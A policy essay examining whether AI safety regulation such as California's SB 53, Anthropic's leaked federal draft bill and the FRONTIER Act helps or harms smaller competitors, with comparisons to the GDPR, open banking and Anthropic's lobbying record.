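Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France. They recorded which vendors each site used before and after enforcement of the GDPR began on 25 May. A week afterwards, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. The sites mostly kept big vendors and dropped small ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained the most. The change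 came from the websites' own choices, not from visitors refusing consent. A website might have kept Google because its product was better or because it seemed legally safer.

Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of the year, perhaps partly because regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020. But advertising, which regulators had examined most closely, was still 6.3% more concentrated than before the law. That should worry anyone who wants strict enforcement, though Johnson and colleagues caution that the long-run figures are less reliable because vendor use was already growing before the law and they had no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison.

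SB 53 will probably have a smaller effect, because a business that buys AI from an exempt start-up breaks no law, whereas a European website could be fined for its own dealings with a small vendor. But a hospital's lawyers may prefer a developer that publishes a safety framework and reports to the state. If customers start to ask for these things, the start-up will have to produce them too, even though the law exempts it. It could publish a short framework cheaply, but would struggle much more if customers expected the outside audits that Illinois requires of the largest developers.

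### When a rule lets newcomers in

Regulation can also open a market to new competitors. Open banking rules let customers share their account data with other banks and financial technology start-ups. Before such rules, a bank that had held a small business's account for ten years knew far more about its finances than rival lenders could. With the customer's permission, a new lender can now see the same records and make a better offer.

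Researchers found that 49 of 168 countries had adopted these policies, according to Columbia Business School. In an early version of the study, *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Babina, Buchak and Gornall (2021) found that venture capital investment in financial start-ups rose by 50% after adoption. Some of this increase might have happened anyway, because countries where people already trusted such start-ups were more likely to adopt the rules. But British records in the later version, by Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), show small businesses forming new relationships with start-up lenders. In the researchers' model, however, loans became more expensive for some riskier customers and for people who preferred to keep their data private.

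Open banking works because it gives newcomers a chance to use something valuable that large banks would otherwise keep to themselves. An exemption only spares newcomers from the rules. SB 53's closest equivalent to open banking is CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. Challengers can also read the leaders' safety frameworks, which saves them some work but doesn't win them customers. A rule that let businesses easily move their records and custom settings from Claude to a rival would be much closer to open banking, and would better support Amodei's claim that regulation can help challengers.

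### Costs that get past the exemption

Regulation may still affect exempt companies through their suppliers. A start-up that spends $1 million a year on Claude would pay only about $83 more if Anthropic passed on the start-up's share of the $5 million cost. But if the government delayed a Claude model by a month, the start-up would also have to wait a month for it. Companies that rent out computing clusters could also have added the cost of SB 1047's customer checks to the rent.

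Investors care about what a company will owe when it is large, even if it owes nothing now. To an investor who wants a 10% return, a bill of $5 million every year forever is equivalent to paying about $50 million today, or less if the bills start in a few years. That would hardly matter to someone valuing a start-up at $5 billion, who would worry much more that a regulator might one day block its best model. Johnson and colleagues cite research finding that venture investment in European technology companies fell when the GDPR arrived, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the law caused the fall.

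Revenue thresholds also go out of date. SB 53's $500 million threshold is already less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, so the law can classify a company as "large" even if it is tiny compared with the leader. If AI revenues keep growing, the exemption will cover fewer real competitors unless legislators raise the threshold.

Sacks made a similar objection about compute in October 2026, when Anthropic's draft federal safety bill was circulating in Congress. The draft treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He wrote in a post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly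 10²⁷ operations used to train leading models, and that richer companies could absorb the costs more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

This is one of Sacks's best arguments, and in it he uses Amodei's own principle against him. A rule doesn't exempt challengers if it treats a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute as a frontier company. At the prices used earlier for California's threshold, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. If the price of compute halved every two years, the same run would cost about $5 million three years later.

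"Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration, at least for now. Only about eighteen models on the list CSIS examined in May were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Most technology companies adapt other people's models and never train one on this scale. They would have more reason to worry if a federal law counted the compute somebody else used to train the original model. A revenue exemption like California's would remove most of the problem for start-ups.

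Legislators could also tie the threshold to the frontier, for example by covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. If that run took 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁶. Small developers would like this, but a model able to help somebody make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a bigger one. Lowering a compute threshold also covers challengers that use compute inefficiently before it covers efficient ones. Even the threshold Sacks thinks too low would miss Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot trained with about half that much compute.

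### Amodei's reply to the capture argument

In a statement on 7 December 2026, Amodei said that regulatory capture is real in some industries but that people misapply the idea to AI regulation. He is mostly right about SB 53. The law requires no licence that could keep competitors out, and it costs small companies little or nothing. Anyone who calls it capture merely because Anthropic liked it is making the mistake scholars made about the radio stations.

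He is less convincing about AI regulation in general. Regulatory capture depends more on what a regulator can do and whom it listens to than on which industry it oversees. An agency that could block new models would have much the same power the Civil Aeronautics Board used to keep out new airlines, and it would rely on a handful of companies for expertise. Exempting small companies would help them only until they grew large enough to need the agency's approval.

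In the same statement, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's staff had turned its proposals into a full legislative text after some congressional offices asked for wording (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). Companies often supply wording to legislators, and this doesn't show that Anthropic meant to harm its rivals. But a company that drafts the law can choose definitions and standards that suit it, even without meaning to. The 10²⁵ threshold could have been an innocent mistake of that kind, and the public objection to it came from Sacks, an opponent who doesn't need Anthropic's goodwill.

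## Critics who want stricter rules, and Anthropic's lobbying record

Sacks thought Anthropic's draft bill would regulate too many companies. Other critics thought it would do too little about the largest ones. They agree with Amodei that AI companies are gaining too much power, but they don't think he or his company should write the law to address it.

### Why they distrust a remedy from Anthropic

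In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) rejected every AI company's plan for how its technology should serve the public.

Karpf is more generous to Amodei, who he thinks has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he argues that Amodei supports only rules that give Anthropic an advantage, and that the company could drop them whenever they got in its way. One of his examples is Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, nearly the same access as employees. Amodei had compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks put up with supervisors because the government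 requires it and fines banks heavily if they misbehave.

Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. An evaluator who works in Anthropic's office and earns a fifth of an Anthropic salary for similar work will probably apply for a job there eventually. If people invested in Anthropic's success raise her pay to match, she depends on them. Karpf compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

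In October Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access. Anthropic says it can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. That is more independence than Karpf expected, though Anthropic could presumably still end the arrangement. In November Amodei asked for a law that would make such access compulsory. It would address Karpf's point about banks but not his question about salaries.

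Karpf would rather start with existing laws. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that the agency could be much more aggressive in enforcing its rules and making AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Sacks also prefers existing law to a new regulator, but he hopes it will place few limits on companies.

A rule isn't bad just because the company that proposed it would benefit. But the critics have good reason to compare Anthropic's proposals with other people's, and for the federal bill, Congress already had a proposal that someone else wrote.

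### Breaking up, taxing or owning the companies

Some critics object that disclosure and testing leave a company as rich and large as before. They prefer remedies that would reduce its power directly.

Under American antitrust law, the government can block mergers that would harm competition, and a court can break up a company that became or stayed a monopoly by shutting out rivals. But growing large by selling a better product is legal, so the government would struggle to win a case against Anthropic while OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX compete with it. The government might have a stronger case against acquisitions like SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, or against deals in which a cloud company both invests in a frontier AI company and rents it chips.

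Breaking up an AI company would reduce the quality of its models less than one might expect. If a court split the company and its compute into two equal halves, then by Kaplan's formula each half's next model would have a prediction error only about 3.5% higher. Customers would also have an extra supplier. But both halves would have to pay for training, and two companies racing each other might be less careful than one.

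Taxes reduce wealth without changing who runs the company. Suppose Congress put an extra 20% tax on AI profits above $10 billion. A company with $18 billion in profit would owe $1.6 billion, which is 320 times the $5 million compliance bill imagined earlier, and a start-up would owe nothing. But the company could reduce its taxable profit by buying more chips, and might end up with a larger share of the world's compute. Taxing compute above a generous allowance would avoid this, but would also tax compute used for safety research.

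Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each big AI company. According to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026), his bill would put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund and let the government block decisions that might harm Americans. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, half the company was worth about $1,400 for every American. Few Americans would receive that money soon, because Anthropic had only just become profitable.

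Sacks opposed the bill, though he said he could "almost support" it as a "stupidity tax" on chief executives who had frightened the public. He thought nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already happening, and he imagined a government using AI to rewrite history and grant benefits only to people who behaved as it wished. President Trump preferred a looser partnership. Officials had discussed having companies hand over shares voluntarily, with the dividends going to American households, an idea Altman first suggested to Trump in early 2025.

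Sanders's bill would spread economic power widely, but public ownership would also give the government a conflict of interest, because it would own the companies it polices. If blocking a model cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 5%, a fund that owned half of the company would lose $25 billion. Officials counting on that money to pay dividends to voters might hesitate to block the model.

### Who controls Anthropic

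Owning ordinary shares in Anthropic would give the public almost no control over the company, which filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Fortune reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board, and that a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through their own company, carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else.

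The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and they can do so without losing the special share's votes. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

These rules should help Anthropic resist investors who want it to release models faster. They also divide power inside the company, as Amodei recommended in June. But neither the trustees nor the founders answer to voters. Amodei said on television that nobody had elected him. The share sale makes it harder for anyone to remove him.

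### SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

Amodei told Baker that Anthropic had objected to the low exemption threshold in SB 1047, but its main objection in the summer of 2024 was to how California would enforce the bill. In July, Anthropic wrote to Senator Wiener, offering to support the bill if he amended it. It wanted the bill to rely on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Readers quoted that passage with alarm in the discussion of *Re: Anthropic’s suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a post on the web forum LessWrong.

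Under pre-harm enforcement, the state can punish a company for poor precautions before anything goes wrong. Anthropic wanted companies to choose their own precautions and pay if they caused a catastrophe. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the state might insist on the wrong ones. That was a reasonable worry in 2024. But punishment after a catastrophe comes too late to protect the victims, and the company may not have enough money to compensate them.

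Wiener accepted several of Anthropic's suggestions. In August he dropped a planned state agency and cut most of the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain, and Newsom vetoed the bill.

The amendments to SB 1047 mostly helped companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model, which included Anthropic and its largest rivals. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's description of proposals that slow frontier companies down. Still, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill even after the amendments, while Anthropic ended up mildly in favour of a law that would have bound it. In December 2026, according to EconoTimes, Amodei described Anthropic's part in this as work on a substitute for the bill.

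Anthropic also criticized New York's RAISE Act in June 2025. Jack Clark complained on X that some definitions were unclear and that the state might punish a company before it had a chance to correct a problem. He also said that large fines for technical violations were a real risk to smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill in the state senate, replied that he had written it not to apply to them. He was mostly right, although the bill's lower threshold for distilled models might have covered a few.

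### The fights over preemption

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, matters a great deal in AI because Congress has passed few laws on it and the states have passed many. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to forbid states to regulate AI for ten years. Amodei opposed the freeze in a New York Times essay on 5 June and asked for a federal transparency law instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He called a ten-year freeze "far too blunt an instrument". Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the White House was annoyed with Anthropic for lobbying against its policies. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

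The administration tried again that autumn. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* describes a leaked draft order that called SB 53 "complex and burdensome" and blamed state AI laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", nearly the phrase Sacks had used about Anthropic a month earlier. Republicans also tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed the bill without it. In December Trump signed an order telling federal officials to challenge state AI laws.

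In these fights, Anthropic risked its relations with the White House to defend laws that applied to it. Complying with SB 53 wasn't very expensive for Anthropic, since the law mostly required what the company already did. But the freeze would have stopped stricter state laws too, so a company that cared only about avoiding regulation should have supported the freeze.

In February 2026 Anthropic also announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and opposes federal preemption of state AI laws unless Congress passes stronger protections. Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, lead the group. An opposing political group, Leading the Future, had raised more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic's gift is consistent with Amodei's stated views, but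 an AI company that helps choose legislators is also using economic power to gain political power, even when it wants those legislators to regulate it.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that state laws should stand unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own plan (Quartz, 2026). A month later, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were reportedly close to proposing an AI bill, but put it on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* attributes this to anonymous sources who spoke to the news site Punchbowl. If the report is true, Anthropic had a great deal of influence over federal law by the summer, whatever its objections were.

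### The draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

On 16 October Politico published the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson said the draft represented the framework the company had promoted since June and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

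Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and argue the case itself, and no other agency or official could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

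Independent evaluators would check companies and their models periodically. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

Congress already had a bill on the same subject, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The two texts differ most on who can stop a model and who checks the evaluators.

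| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a frontier model | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Need a licence, which the department can revoke |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, at the department's request | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
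| When a judge considers the case | Before the model is blocked | Usually after the secretary's final order |
| Federal safety standards | The department can't set them | The department sets minimum requirements and reviews them every year |
| State laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Overridden | Overridden, but state attorneys general can help enforce the federal law |

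The FRONTIER Act is an imperfect standard for comparison. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the bill's June discussion draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework, but said Congress shouldn't pass it in that form. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

### Whether the draft spares small developers

The compute threshold in Anthropic's draft would exempt fewer small developers than those in the FRONTIER Act or SB 53. At the prices used earlier, a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations costs about $42 million. A start-up that paid for one would have trained a frontier model as Anthropic's draft defines it, but not as either of the other two does.

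The FRONTIER Act also ties a company's duties more closely to its size. Every developer above the Act's compute threshold must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer needs a safety framework and a yearly outside audit only if, over the past three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Licensed evaluators assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that had spent $400 million on AI would be exempt from both the audits and the licensed evaluations.

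Under the FRONTIER Act, that start-up could still face fines of up to $1 million a day for violating the reporting rules, whereas SB 53 has no fine for smaller frontier developers. The secretary could also block its models. But the department may raise the thresholds as training gets cheaper, and it must consider doing so every two years. It can't lower them, so an efficient and dangerous model could stay outside the law until Congress acted.

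Small developers might still like one feature of Anthropic's draft. If evaluators can certify themselves, they will probably compete on price, and a cheap assessment matters more to a start-up than to Anthropic. Unfortunately, the largest companies could buy the cheap assessment too.

Amodei told Baker that Anthropic looks for rules that exempt smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act fits that principle better than the text Anthropic was circulating.

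### Whether it constrains large ones

The draft would constrain frontier companies more than SB 53 does, because it requires outside evaluation and creates a way to stop a model. Hashim also thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. But he and other safety advocates thought its weaknesses mattered much more.

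Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering companies the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The complaint is fair. Companies also choose their own evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, but a licensed evaluator has to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It also has much more to lose by going easy on a client, because it can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to be unsafe.

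Hashim's second complaint was that the draft makes a dangerous model very hard to block. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it didn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. A judge would be unlikely to overlook that harm, since the department would have to prove it to bring the case, but the one-sided instruction could decide a close case.

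The FRONTIER Act has nearly the opposite problem. Suppose the secretary decides a danger is too urgent for any warning and orders a company to switch off a model on 1 March. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has thirty days to decide. If he makes the order final on the last day the act allows, the company can't ask a judge to overturn it on ordinary legal grounds until 15 April. That six-week wait is long for a company that earns back much of a model's cost in its first few months. Even then, the judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it.

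Anthropic's draft takes Amodei's comparison with courts literally by giving the decision to somebody independent of both the company and the president. The government's order against Fable 5 in June shows why the company would want that. But a model can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare the case. A better law would let the secretary stop a model at once and require him to justify the decision to a judge within a few days.

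The threshold of $1 billion or 50 people is less of a difference than the headlines suggested, because the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. But the Act's list of dangers is longer than the one in Anthropic's draft. It includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight. Under Anthropic's draft, the government apparently couldn't block a model for helping people make nerve gas.

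Calvin thought Anthropic's draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order restricting a frontier model. Both bills override state laws like SB 53, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In California's public-nuisance suit against OpenAI, for example, a state judge might still make the company pay for damage, but couldn't order it to suspend a model that might cause a catastrophe. This would closely resemble the deterrence that Anthropic asked for in 2024.

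Under Anthropic's June framework, as the Institute for Security and Technology described it, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Under the October draft, failing a test wouldn't be enough for the government to do that. The Commerce Department also couldn't set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so Congress would have to pass another law whenever the rules fell behind. Hashim found this indefensible from a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thought AI might be fully improving itself within a year.

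The draft therefore fits Amodei's description badly in both respects. It would cover more small developers than the bill Congress already had and constrain the large ones less. This combination would be surprising from a company using regulation to crush start-ups, which would want heavy duties as well as a low threshold. Hashim quotes a simpler explanation from Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

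### How Anthropic replied

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics a few days after the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length. Cimino explained that congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework written as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. The ideas in Amodei's September essay on pacing, for example, were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into law, so the draft lacked the measure that would do most to slow frontier companies.

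On preemption, Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only narrowly, and only with a very strong federal standard. He admitted that the draft's language needed work, and said Anthropic would make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress would vote for an AI bill only if it limited regulation somewhere. This is probably true, and it's a decent reason to accept some preemption at the end of a negotiation. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had offered it at the start, in exchange for a federal standard that wasn't very strong.

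Cimino defended the role of courts because the power to stop a model is substantial and officials could abuse it. He compared the draft with how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants, and agreed that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz answered that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. Even in workplace safety, he noted, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wanted officials to take the model down first and argue about it afterwards. He took the risk of abuse seriously, but thought a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court was better than the improvised one the government had used against Fable 5.

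Cimino also said the draft wouldn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If so, it might not have prevented the order against Fable 5, which relied on export law. Anthropic would then have made it harder for the government to stop a dangerous model through an open process, while remaining exposed to the kind of order that had hurt it. The FRONTIER Act addresses this more directly by barring any official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the act's own procedure.

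Cimino replied that Anthropic had copied the damage threshold from California's SB 53 and was willing to reconsider it. But SB 53 uses those figures to decide which dangers a company has to assess and disclose, while the draft uses them to decide when the government may act, which is much more serious. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so a judge applying the draft might have had to let the models keep running unless the government could show that something far worse was about to happen.

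According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in his December statement that he hadn't read the text, that it wasn't a formal bill, and that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document. He conceded that the preemption language was too broad, but said Anthropic's position on regulation hadn't changed.

It's plausible that the head of a large company didn't read a document his lobbyists had sent to a few offices. But in October, Anthropic's spokesperson had told the press that Congress should act on its policies. If Amodei had no part in the draft, his essays are an unreliable guide to what his company asks for in private, and people who judge Anthropic by them are giving it too much credit. His explanation also covers only the preemption clause. The low compute threshold, the self-certified evaluators and the difficult route to a blocking order were substantive choices that a team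 could also have made in a shorter document.

Anthropic's record before October is better than the draft. The company opposed the ten-year freeze when supporting it would have been easier, endorsed SB 53 before any other large AI company, and paid for a campaign against weak preemption. Its lobbying has been least impressive on bills that would let the government act before any harm occurs, as SB 1047 originally would have. Amodei said in December that he would personally join the company's lobbying in Congress and the states over the coming months, which will make it harder for him to distance himself from the next draft.
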